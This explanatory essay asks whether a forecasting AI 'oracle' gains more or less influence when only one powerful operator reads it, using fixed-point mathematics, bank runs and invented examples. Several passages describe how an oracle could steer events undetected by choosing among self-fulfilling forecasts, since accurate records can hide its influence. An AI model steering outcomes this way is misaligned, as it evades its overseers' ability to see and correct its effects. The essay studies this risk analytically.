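# Does restricting an oracle's audience to one powerful operator concentrate its influence?

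## How can an oracle's forecast change the event it forecasts?

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that answers questions or gives forecasts and takes no other action. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes the hope that a system that only reports what it believes will not acquire the drive to reshape the world, which is what makes goal-directed agents dangerous. The best-known current proposal for such a system is "Scientist AI", a programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

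A forecast can change the event it describes because people act on what they read. Economic forecasts move market prices, and election forecasts change how many people vote. The forecast then becomes one of the causes of the event, so an oracle that cannot act directly can still affect events through its readers. One response is to restrict the oracle's audience to a single person. People disagree about whether this reduces the oracle's influence or concentrates it when that person is powerful.

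### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a town's transport manager asks an oracle how likely it is that bus route 12 will still be running in a year. She is the operator, the person or body that questions the oracle and acts on its answers. The oracle answers with a probability, p, called the report.

She posts the number at the bus stops. Passengers who see a low number buy cars or arrange lifts. Fare revenue falls, and the county, which sets the budget by passenger numbers, becomes more likely to close the route. A high number has the opposite effect. This makes the report a performative forecast, one that changes the probability of the event it describes.

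The reaction function, f(p), gives the probability of the event once p has been reported and readers have responded. Take an invented one for route 12:

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

If the oracle reports 0.8, the chance of survival becomes 0.6. The optimism helped the route, but the report was still too high. If the oracle reports 0.2, the chance becomes 0.3, so the report was too low. The only report that matches the chance it produces is 0.4, the solution to p = 0.2 + 0.5p. Such a report is a fixed point, meaning it is still correct after readers have acted on it, so that f(p) = p.

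Observers can easily mistake a fixed point for a forecast without influence. Suppose that before anyone posted a forecast, passengers vaguely put the route's chances at 0.6. By the same formula, its real chance was then 0.5. The posted forecast of 0.4 was exactly right, but it also lowered the route's chance by 0.1. Nobody could detect this effect by comparing the oracle's forecasts with what happened. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) makes the general point that when a forecaster's reports match outcomes they helped to produce, an observer may conclude that the forecaster is very good and is not affecting anything.

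A forecast can also have more than one fixed point. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer too. A report of 0.1 would discourage investment and effort enough to make itself accurate, and a report of 0.9 would encourage both enough to do the same. A report of 0.8 would also be accurate, but that fixed point is unstable. The facts about the startup do not determine which of the three the oracle should give.

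Passengers on route 12 move the outcome toward the forecast. They might have moved it away if a low number had set off a campaign to fill the buses. A forecast is self-fulfilling if it causes the outcome it predicts, and self-defeating if it prevents that outcome. Neither effect is in itself a malfunction, because a town consults an oracle about its buses in order to act on the answer. Heitzig and Perdomo both regard this kind of influence as the purpose of forecasting.

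### From Morgenstern to the proofs of 1954

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, trace the worry that a forecast can change what it forecasts at least to the logician John Venn, who remarked in 1866 that publishing general observations about human conduct may alter that conduct. The economist Oskar Morgenstern was the first to build a full case on this worry. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", 1928), he argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible in general, because if enough people believe a forecast, their reactions will falsify it. One of his illustrations involved only two people, Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, each trying to act on a prediction of what the other will do.

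Morgenstern had self-defeating forecasts in mind. Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert K. Merton named the opposite case the self-fulfilling prophecy. His standard example is a run on a sound bank. Merton's definition is narrower than current usage because it requires the belief to be false at the start and to become true through the behaviour it provokes. King and Mertens count any prediction that brings about its own truth. In 1957, the philosopher Karl Popper called all such effects the "Oedipus effect".

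The mathematical reply to Morgenstern came in two papers in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon studied elections, where a published poll may change the result. Both papers used a fixed-point theorem from topology to show that a correct public forecast can exist even though people react to it, if the reaction is continuous and the quantities stay within bounds. In the bus example, this guarantees that a correct forecast, such as 0.4, exists.

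The proofs did not give a procedure for finding the number, and their guarantee did not carry over to every setting. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo's recent positive result uses a different standard. His forecaster may choose its forecasts partly at random, and they count as valid if they match outcomes on average, both overall and within many specified groups. Under this standard, a learning algorithm can find valid forecasts efficiently by issuing predictions and observing the outcomes, even when it starts with no knowledge of how people react.

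Perdomo warns that a forecaster can meet this standard and still be useless. For example, an oracle might report 0.5 for every bus route in the county, and readers might respond half-heartedly, so that each route does have an even chance of surviving. The reports are valid, but they don't help anyone tell which routes will survive. Different reports might have led to outcomes that were far easier to predict. So answering the old question of whether a correct public forecast exists does little to establish whether that forecast is a good one to issue.

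### Private and public predictions

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster does not announce, from a public one. This distinction is the closest the classical literature comes to a theory of restricted audiences. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains it using a market in which suppliers decide what to bring partly by the price they expect. The correct private prediction is the price that solves the market's equations. An announcement changes the price suppliers expect and therefore the actual price, so a correct public prediction has to allow for its own effect.

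For route 12, the correct private prediction is 0.5 and the correct public one is 0.4. If the manager posted the private figure, the chance would fall to 0.45 and the posted number would be wrong. A public forecaster therefore needs to know more than a private one. Palacio-Vera stresses that this includes both how strongly readers will react and how far they will believe the forecast, because each degree of belief has its own correct public prediction. If passengers move only halfway from their old guess of 0.6 towards the posted figure, the correct public prediction for route 12 rises from 0.4 to about 0.47. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster knows all this, and on that assumption they concluded that the serious difficulties of social forecasting lie in getting the private prediction right.

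But the distinction depends on who holds the private prediction. It works for an economist who writes down a price, shows it to no one and has no grain to sell. It also works for the transport manager if she keeps the number to herself and has no say in what happens to the route. Passengers then travel as before, and the prediction of 0.5 stays correct.

Now suppose she controls the budget and follows a simple rule. If the report is below 0.5, she moves the drivers to other routes, and route 12's chance of survival becomes 0.1. If the report is 0.5 or higher, she signs a new lease on the buses, and the chance becomes 0.9. The table shows the route's chance of survival under each arrangement, using invented numbers.

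| Report | Passengers read it | Only the manager reads it; she has no control | Only the manager reads it; she controls the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In the last column, no passenger has seen the report, yet it has more effect than when the whole town could read it. The old private prediction of 0.5 is no longer correct. There are two fixed points, 0.1 and 0.9, with very different consequences for the people who use the bus. A different rule would give different numbers, and a manager who rescued failing routes would make low reports self-defeating. The example does show that "private" has two meanings. A forecast that only one person sees is private in the everyday sense, but if that person's behaviour helps decide the outcome, it has to be treated like a public forecast in Grunberg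 and Modigliani's scheme, because a correct report must allow for its own effect.

This is an inference from their model, which they built for a market rather than a single decision-maker. Later work in the same line does not cover the single decision-maker either. Palacio-Vera's model has a very large number of actors, each with a negligible effect on the whole, which is the opposite of one powerful operator.

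In practical forecasting, however, many readers have power over the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on performative prediction, gives the example of a bank whose scoring model marks an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the repayments harder to meet, and the applicant defaults. In a hospital example, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, the clinical team withdraws life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The review also describes a self-defeating hospital forecast, in which a warning that a discharged patient is likely to be readmitted prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. None of these forecasts needs a wider audience to change the outcome. The examples illustrate a mechanism but do not measure how often it operates.

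King and Mertens's main example, a study that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968, provides some experimental evidence. Teachers at an elementary school received the names of pupils who, according to a test, were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. The researchers had picked the names at random, about a fifth of the children. Only the teachers read the forecast, and apparently neither the pupils nor their parents knew about it. Eight months later the named children had gained significantly more in IQ than the others. King and Mertens note that later reviewers warned against overstating the size of such effects. Also, because the researchers made up the forecast, the study tests the effect of an expectation, not the behaviour of a forecaster.

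Their other leading case is police software that predicts where crime will occur. The department sends more patrols to the predicted area and the patrols record more crime there, so the prediction looks right even if the amount of crime hasn't changed. The same problem can arise with any oracle whose accuracy is judged from its operator's own records, because the operator's response to a forecast can change what gets recorded.

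### Why the question is live in 2026

AI forecasters are now good enough for powerful people to want them. On September 5 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions looked only about four months ahead. In a Metaculus tournament last spring, ten professionals narrowly outscored a team of leading bots over 99 questions. The gap was too small to rule out chance, although nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* rates AI as level with or ahead of top humans on standard questions, but probably still behind them on questions of the form "if we do this, what follows?". Selling to restricted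 audiences is already normal business. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes sales to hedge funds and work for the British government. Proposals for safe AI that only predicts, such as Scientist AI, would make such systems central to advanced AI.

### Two arguments about a single reader

The argument for a restricted audience is that a forecast affects events only through the people who know of it. If only one operator reads the forecast, voters, traders and passengers behave as they would have anyway. The oracle can set off fewer reactions, so it has less influence on the outcome.

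The opposing argument is that readers' power matters much more than their number. A head of government or the chief of a large company can change an outcome with one decision, while a million ordinary readers might barely affect it. If such a person is an oracle's only reader, the oracle has the most effective means of action it could have, and there are no other readers to notice when its answers start to steer events.

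## Does a self-fulfilling forecast need many readers?

A self-fulfilling forecast needs only one reader, provided that reader's decisions affect the outcome. A forecast p is a fixed point when f(p) = p, where f(p) is the probability of the outcome once p has been reported, and this condition does not include the number of readers. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a correct forecast in the same way and does not specify who the readers are. The size of the audience can matter only by changing f.

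Route 12's reaction function, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, could come from thousands of passengers deciding whether to buy cars, or from a single county treasurer who reads the forecast in private and funds the route in proportion to it. The correct report is 0.4 in both cases.

But a single reader can easily make f jump, which a large public would seldom do. The 1954 proofs that a correct public forecast exists do not cover functions that jump.

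### Brouwer's theorem and the need for continuity

The proofs rest on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single probability, this reduces to the intermediate value theorem, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, present Simon's argument as a drawing exercise. A square has the report along the bottom and the resulting probability, f, up the side. The diagonal from bottom left to top right contains all the points where the two are equal. A line drawn from any point on the left edge, f(0), to any point on the right edge, f(1), must touch the diagonal if the pencil never lifts or leaves the square. The point where they touch is a fixed point.

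The same argument works in algebra, using the gap f(p) − p. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. If it changes without jumps, it must equal zero at some report from 0 to 1. For route 12, the gap falls from 0.2 at p = 0 to −0.3 at p = 1, and it is zero at p = 0.4.

Continuity means that a very small change in the report produces only a very small change in the event's probability. If f jumps, its graph can get from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it. Critics of Grunberg and Modigliani have attacked the assumption of continuity. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel (1995) for the view that continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour that the theorem rarely applies.

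That objection is stronger against a single reader than against a public. A public's response is smoother because it adds up the decisions of many people who change their minds at different points, whereas one decision-maker often faces a yes-or-no choice. Hospitals, for example, often build prediction models into their protocols with a fixed threshold, so that only patients on one side of it get the treatment (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*).

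In their main example, which is hypothetical, a medical centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, so it reserves the therapy for those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have short predicted survival and lose the treatment, although it would have helped them because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. They die sooner as a result, and the model then separates the two groups of patients even better than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if it ranks patients at least as well after deployment as before, which is a different test from f(p) = p.

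They also prove a result that helps with the problem in the bus example, where a forecast's accuracy could hide its influence. In their setting, if a model's probabilities were right before the centre began to use it and are still right afterwards, using the model did not change the outcomes. Checking the model against records from before deployment can therefore reveal an influence that later records don't show.

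### One operator and a crowd with the same leverage

No published study appears to vary the number of readers while holding their combined power fixed, so the comparison has to use invented numbers.

Suppose a village shop has a 0.25 chance of surviving the year at its current rent and a 0.75 chance if the landlord cuts the rent. An oracle forecasts the shop's survival, and the landlord is the only reader. She will cut the rent only if the forecast exceeds 0.5, because she doesn't want to subsidise a shop that will probably fail. Her leverage, meaning how far her action moves the probability, is 0.5. If the oracle reports 0.5 or less, the shop's chance stays at 0.25, but if it reports more, the chance rises to 0.75. A report of either 0.25 or 0.75 would therefore be correct.

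Suppose that several thousand villagers read the forecast and the landlord does not. Each villager will start using the shop again if the report exceeds a personal threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a report of 0.3 brings back 30% of them. If everyone returned, the shop's chance would be 0.75, so together the villagers have as much leverage as the landlord. Given a report p, the shop's chance is f(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p, and the only correct report is 0.5.

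Acting on a forecast can also make the event less likely. Suppose the oracle forecasts the chance that the shop closes, and readers help when that chance looks high. Help lowers the chance from 0.75 to 0.25. If the landlord reads a figure above 0.5, she cuts the rent and the chance of closure falls to 0.25. Otherwise she does nothing and it stays at 0.75. Every possible report to her is therefore wrong by at least 0.25. With the villagers as readers, a report of p makes the chance of closure f(p) = 0.75 − 0.5p, so 0.5 is again correct.

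| Report | Survival, landlord reads | Survival, villagers read | Closure, landlord reads | Closure, villagers read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Correct reports | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |

In the survival case, an oracle whose only reader is the landlord can largely determine whether the shop survives by choosing between two correct answers, a choice it doesn't have when its readers are the villagers. Audience size seems to explain the difference, and intermediate audiences seem to confirm this. If an odd number of readers, N, share the same leverage equally and have evenly spaced thresholds, the correct survival reports are 0.5 − 0.25/N and 0.5 + 0.25/N. For three readers, these are about 0.42 and 0.58. For 101 readers, they are 0.4975 and 0.5025, which are too close together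 for the choice to matter.

However, the narrowing depends on the spread of the thresholds. If every villager had the landlord's threshold of 0.5, thousands would act at the same moment, and the correct reports would again be 0.25 and 0.75. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (2018) makes the related point that users who are all alike respond to the same forecast of crowding in the same way, which makes them hard to coordinate. Conversely, a landlord who cut the rent in proportion to the report could reproduce the villagers' function exactly.

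A crowd can also have several fixed points without any jump. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI forecasting a run on a bank, with a smooth reaction function for its readers:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The correct reports are the fixed points of f, which are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that, by Banach's theorem, the fixed point is unique if the absolute slope of f stays below some limit smaller than 1. Here the slope at 0.6 is about 1.2, so that condition fails. A steep response is plausible in a bank run, because each depositor's best decision depends on what the others do, and many may start withdrawing at about the same point.

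So a sole operator is more likely than a large public to respond abruptly. Which reports would be correct depends on how abruptly the readers respond, and the number of readers is a poor guide to that.

### Cases with no correct report

Boeken and colleagues give an epidemic version of the example of the landlord who rescues the shop. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. There will be few cases if they impose it and many if they don't. A forecast above one half therefore ensures few cases, and any other forecast ensures many, so every forecast is off by at least 0.5. Boeken and colleagues propose forecasting the outcome of each policy separately.

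In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) describe the same conflict as a repeated game. One agent reads each day's forecast and then decides whether an event happens. By making the event happen only when the forecast is below 50%, this single reader can keep the forecaster's measured error at 50 percentage points or more, whatever method the forecaster uses.

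The landlord who backed likely survivors also responded in a jump, yet two reports were correct because the jump was upwards. In the drawing, the line starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it can avoid meeting the diagonal only by jumping down across it. That requires a reader whose reaction to a higher report makes the event less likely. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski covers functions that never fall, and Heitzig describes using it in place of Brouwer's as trading continuity for monotonicity. For a single probability, this means that if a higher forecast never leads readers to make the event less likely, at least one report is correct, however abruptly they act. A powerful operator who wants to prevent what the oracle predicts may leave no correct report.

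The simplest of several ways to restore a correct answer is to make the landlord's response gradual. Suppose her rent cut grows steadily from nothing at a closure report of 0.45 to the full amount at 0.55, and that half the cut does half the good. Then f falls steeply but without a jump, and 0.5 becomes correct. A gradual response does not guarantee a single correct answer. If she made the same change in the survival case, 0.25 and 0.75 would remain correct and 0.5 would also become correct. That third answer is fragile, because an error of 0.01 in the report would shift the shop's chance of survival by 0.05.

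A coin toss also works, even if the operator uses it only at the threshold. If the landlord tosses a coin whenever the closure report is exactly 0.5, the chance of closure after that report is halfway between 0.25 and 0.75, which is 0.5. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses this idea in a more abstract setting. Its oracle is a mathematical device that answers whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. There is no contradiction if the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability, because the program then outputs 1 with probability one half, and at that value both answers are permissible. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*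 (2025) uses Kakutani's theorem, a relative of Brouwer's that allows a range of responses at a single point, to prove that such oracles exist.

An oracle's uncertainty about its reader can have the same effect as a graded response. Oesterheld and colleagues treat f(p) as the forecaster's own belief about what will follow a report, averaged over everything the forecaster does not know. Suppose the oracle knows that the landlord has a threshold but considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. From the oracle's point of view, her reaction function in the closure case is 0.75 − 0.5p, the same as the crowd's, and 0.5 is the correct report. But that report is correct only relative to what the oracle knows. Someone who knew her threshold would put the chance of closure at either 0.25 or 0.75. The smoothing also fades if the oracle answers her many times and learns her threshold, which is easier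 with one reader than with thousands of strangers.

Finally, the forecaster can vary the forecasts. Against the contrary agent, Foster and Hart suggest forecasting 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. The event then happens every other day and every forecast is close to 50%, so the record looks perfect if an assessor groups nearby forecasts together. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can achieve this against any strategy, even if the agent sees every forecast in advance. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) describes the general technique. If the gap between forecast and outcome is continuous, the forecaster issues the forecast at which the gap is zero. If the gap jumps past zero, the forecaster randomises between two neighbouring forecasts so that their errors cancel. Perdomo's guarantee for randomised forecasts also allows f to jump anywhere.

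These records are accurate only on average. The event never happens after a forecast of 50.01% and always happens after one of 49.99%, so anyone who knew the agent's rule could predict each day's outcome perfectly, even though the published forecast would be about 50%.

### A linear model

For readers who respond gradually, a straight line is often a good enough description of f:

f(p) = b + sp

Here b is the event's probability after a report of zero, and the slope s is the change in the event's probability per unit change in the report. Setting f(p) equal to p gives the fixed point b/(1 − s), which is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for route 12. For the villagers who rescue the shop, the slope is −0.5, so the fixed point is 0.75/1.5 = 0.5.

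Published models use the same line in other notation. Oesterheld and colleagues set its fixed point and slope directly in their simulations. One of the two models in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) makes the final probability a weighted average of the forecast and the event's initial probability, and the weight on the forecast is the slope.

If both an operator and the public read the report, their slopes add up:

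s = s(operator) + s(public)

Each slope is the reader's responsiveness multiplied by the reader's leverage. If the county treasurer moves from no funding to full funding as the report rises from 0 to 1, and full funding adds 0.3 to the route's chance, her slope is 0.3. If the same rise brings back half of the lost passengers, and the return of all of them would add 0.4, the public's slope is 0.2. These slopes add up to 0.5, and a single operator with a slope of 0.5 would produce the same f. Adding the slopes assumes that readers respond to the report and not to each other. If passengers who never saw the forecast buy cars because they notice the treasurer cutting the timetable, their reaction is part of her leverage.

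The model also shows how much an accurate forecast changes the event. Suppose that readers would otherwise have acted on a belief m. Without a forecast, the probability is b + sm. With a correct report p\*, it is b + sp\*. The difference is

s × (p\* − m)

The effect of a correct forecast is the slope multiplied by the change in what readers believe. For route 12 this is 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.1, the same fall as before. A single reader with the same slope and the same mistaken belief would have caused the same fall. A correct forecast has no effect if its readers already believe it, however powerful they are.

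The slope also matters for a forecaster who learns by trial and error. Suppose a county faces the same situation every year and its forecaster always reports the frequency that followed the previous report. On route 12, a first report of 0.9 would lead to 0.65, then 0.525, then about 0.46. The distance from 0.4 halves each time because the slope is 0.5. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a general version of this result, in which repeatedly retraining a prediction model settles on a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. With the landlord who rescues the shop, the forecaster would alternate between reports of 0.25 and 0.75 forever.

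A straight line cannot describe either version of the landlord. Because probabilities stay between 0 and 1, a rising line has a slope of at most 1. It has only one fixed point unless its slope is exactly 1. The landlord's response has a slope of zero at every report except her threshold, where the slope is infinite. Someone who tested her with reports of 0.3 and 0.4 would conclude that she ignored forecasts. For a threshold reader, the leverage measures what the oracle can change better than the slope at any one report does.

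### The perverse donor

A thought experiment that has circulated in AI safety since 2019 shows that a slope of exactly 1 has strange results even without a jump. A rich donor can give a charity up to £2,000,000 and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the amount, then tears up the cheque and writes a new one for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor instead adds £1, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Neither figure depends on the £1,000,000 the donor meant to give, and both would be the same if the donor subtracted or added a penny instead of a pound.

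Suppose we add one more rule: the donor gives £1 more than any prediction up to £1,999,999, but gives the charity nothing if the prediction is higher. No prediction can then be accurate, because the donation drops abruptly from £2,000,000 to nothing when the prediction passes that limit.

The donor is the only reader in this story. The charity also knows the number because it makes the prediction, but this doesn't affect the donation. The donor has complete control over the outcome and changes the donation by one pound for every pound change in the prediction, so the slope s is 1. In the linear model, the formula for the correct report, b/(1 − s), then involves division by zero, and the correct report moves to the end of the range.

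A less responsive donor would do far less damage. Suppose the new cheque is a weighted average of the original £1,000,000 and the prediction, minus the spiteful £1. If the weight on the prediction is s, the accurate prediction is £1,000,000 minus £1/(1 − s). The spite costs the charity £2 at a weight of 0.5 and £100 at a weight of 0.99. It costs the whole gift only when the weight is within about a millionth of 1. Real donors probably respond too little to do much harm, because large gifts usually come out of a slow process involving several people with their own purposes, few of whom would rewrite a cheque because of a prediction.

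A forecast is more likely to greatly change what a sole reader does if it gives them new information about what is possible. For example, the owner of a company that makes £100,000 a year might ask a capable AI what next year's profit will be. If the answer is zero, she may conclude that the AI has foreseen some disaster, and close the company. If the answer is £10 million, she may look for the only one of her projects that could conceivably earn that much, cancel the rest and put all her money into it. Either forecast could then come true without anyone else seeing it.

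## When does keeping a forecast secret reduce its influence?

Secrecy can reduce a forecast's influence much more when most of its effect comes from people other than the operator. It would not have protected the company owner from her AI's forecast, because she was the only reader whose actions mattered. In the linear model, secrecy reduces the public's slope to zero, without anyone having to estimate that slope or persuade the public to stay calm. The oracle then has to allow for only one person's reactions. The benefit is largest when the public would otherwise respond strongly and in the direction of the forecast.

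### A fuel shortage

Suppose an oracle forecasts the chance that a region's petrol stations will run dry this week, and the operator is the manager who supplies them. If nobody reacts, the chance is 0.25. A manager who expects a shortage holds fuel back for ambulances, which leaves less at the pumps, and her slope is 0.2. Motorists who expect a shortage fill their tanks early, and their slope is 0.5. Without a forecast, they buy petrol as usual. If she publishes the report,

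f(p) = 0.25 + 0.2p + 0.5p

and the correct report is 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83. If she keeps it to herself, the last term disappears and the correct report is 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31.

Both forecasts are accurate, but the published one more than triples the chance of a shortage, while the secret one raises it by only 0.06. The gap is this wide because each side's reaction raises the correct report, which makes the other side react more. Motorists alone would have raised the chance by 0.25 and the manager alone raises it by 0.06, which adds up to 0.31, but publication raises it by 0.58. Secrecy therefore also reduces the manager's reaction, since she holds back less fuel after reading 0.31 than she would after reading 0.83.

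These figures assume that motorists would otherwise have no thought of a shortage. If rumours have already given them a belief m, they act on that instead, and the correct secret report becomes (0.25 + 0.5m)/0.8. The general formula for how much publication adds is

s(public) × (p(public) − m) / (1 − s(operator))

where p(public) is the correct published report.

| Motorists' belief without a forecast | Chance of a shortage, forecast secret | Chance of a shortage, forecast published |
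|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

In the last row, motorists are already certain that the pumps will run dry, so publishing a forecast of 0.83 would calm them slightly. Keeping the forecast secret would not reduce their panic, because secrecy only prevents a panic that the forecast itself would start.

### Prophecies that need a crowd

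It is sensible for a motorist to fill up early if everyone else is about to do the same, and bank runs work the same way. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told the best-known version as a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is flourishing until a false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Factory workers queue there on a Wednesday, and by the end of Thursday the bank has failed.

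*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) breaks a bank run into steps. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws her money, which persuades a second to do the same, and their withdrawals persuade a third. Even a depositor who doubts the rumour has good reason to join them, because withdrawing needlessly would hurt her much less than leaving her money in a bank that fails. Suppose she has £10,000 in the bank and thinks there is a 5% chance that it will fail and leave her with nothing. Queueing to withdraw takes an afternoon, while staying at home carries an expected loss of £500.

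Investment bubbles depend even more on a crowd. Biggs's example is Charles Ponzi, who promised investors in Boston a profit of 50% in 45 days and paid the early ones with money from those who came later. By January 1920 his agent had recruited seventeen people, and in July about twenty thousand invested. The forecast of high returns was correct for the early investors as long as new ones kept arriving, but Ponzi would have had to pay a lone investor out of her own deposit.

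An AI forecaster could make a prophecy of this kind. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask how people could safely use powerful AI models that only predict. In one of their examples, people ask a model for a stock's price a year from now and trade on the answer. If the model predicts a decline, they sell, and the selling causes the decline.

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why people might not refuse to bring about a bad future. People are poor judges of distant and complicated futures, so a bad one may look good to them. They may also bring about a future they all recognise as bad. For example, every shareholder would prefer the price to rise, but anyone who hears that it will fall does better by selling, and this selling lowers the price.

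If the forecast never reaches the shareholders, none of them has a reason to sell before the others. American bank regulators already rely on this kind of secrecy. In June 2008, depositors ran on the bank IndyMac immediately after Senator Charles Schumer released letters about its condition. The regulators responded that they do not comment publicly on the condition of open banks because such comments can cause runs.

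Secrecy can also be partial. In *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, Cornand and Heinemann (2008) study settings where people benefit from acting alike, so they react to an announcement more than its information justifies. They conclude that an authority should always make its information as precise as possible but, under certain conditions, give it to only some of the public. People have less reason to follow an announcement if they know that many others haven't seen it. This is strong theoretical support for restricting the audience, but it concerns markets with many participants, not a recipient who could change the outcome alone.

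The evidence is less clear on how much harm secrecy prevents in practice. Research that Biggs reviews suggests that runs forced sound American banks to suspend withdrawals in 1893, but there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable, the banks that failed already differed from those that survived. Solvent banks could survive because they kept the confidence of their large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances. So a few wealthy, well-informed people could stop a crowd's prophecy from fulfilling itself.

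### Does a sole operator escape these traps?

Suppose a bank owes its depositors £100 million. Its loans will bring in £110 million if it waits for borrowers to repay them, but only £80 million if it has to sell them in a hurry. If the bank has a thousand depositors, anyone who expects the others to withdraw should try to withdraw first, because the money will run out before everyone is paid.

If one person owns all the deposits, no other depositor can withdraw before her. She gets £80 million if she withdraws now and £100 million if she waits, so a forecast of a run gives her no reason to start one.

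But she escapes only if she understands why the bank would fail. If she takes the forecast as news about the loans, and comes to believe there is more than a 20% chance that all the borrowers will default next year, £80 million today looks better than waiting. She withdraws, the bank fails, and the forecast proves correct. Biggs's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires this kind of misunderstanding, in which at least some of the people involved think their belief merely reflected the facts when it helped to create them. An operator who bears the whole loss no longer needs to withdraw before anyone else, but she can still misunderstand the forecast in this way.

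A natural experiment in Argentina comes close to testing whether the sole reader of a forecast escapes its influence. Argentina's central bank keeps a registry in which banks rate their own borrowers. Before 1998, banks could see each other's ratings only for borrowers who owed more than $200,000 in total or had a poor credit record. In April 1998 the central bank announced that it would share the ratings of almost all borrowers, but banks probably did not receive them until July.

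In *Public Information and Coordination*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2009) used this delay to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of new information. They compared borrowers just below the old threshold with borrowers just above it. In the months between the announcement and the release, firms' debt to banks that had privately rated them a poor risk fell by 15%. The same firms' debt to banks that had rated them highly fell only after the release. According to the journal version (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2011), the pessimistic banks had learned nothing new about the firms, but cut their lending because they anticipated how other lenders would react.

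In the long run, firms whose ratings became public had 8% less debt on average, but only firms with more than one lender showed this effect. That fits the argument that a forecast's sole reader has no reason to fear other readers' reactions, just as a firm's only lender has no other lenders to fear. However, a sole lender already knew the rating because it had written it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of publicizing bad news that a bank already has, and doesn't show how a sole lender would react to a new and alarming forecast from an oracle.

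Few operators bear the whole loss anyway. In a fuel shortage the manager loses some sales, but the motorists can't get to work.

### When a famous forecaster defeats his own forecasts

A strong public reaction does not always make a forecast come true. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) discusses the investor Warren Buffett as a human oracle. The market rarely responds to one investment manager's opinion, but many people follow Buffett because of his record and because he invests his company's money in what he recommends.

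Suppose Buffett buys a stock at $30 and the size of his purchase alone raises the price to $33. Levmore argues that other investors can still rationally follow him, since he probably expects a gain of more than 10%. Their purchases raise the price again. In the linear model, the first $3 comes from the operator's slope and the rest from the public's. If Buffett could hide his purchases, which is difficult at that scale, he would remove only the public's part. If he has misjudged the company, the forecast fulfils itself only until disappointing earnings eventually lower the price.

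His warnings, on the other hand, can turn out wrong because people heed them. Levmore imagines Buffett announcing that he avoids private equity (firms that invest in companies whose shares the public can't trade) because it is overvalued. His followers take their money out, so the firms have less to invest, back only their best candidates and earn a higher average return. Suppose they have ten equally large candidates, with returns of 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%. Backing all ten would earn 11% on average, but backing only the best five would earn 16%.
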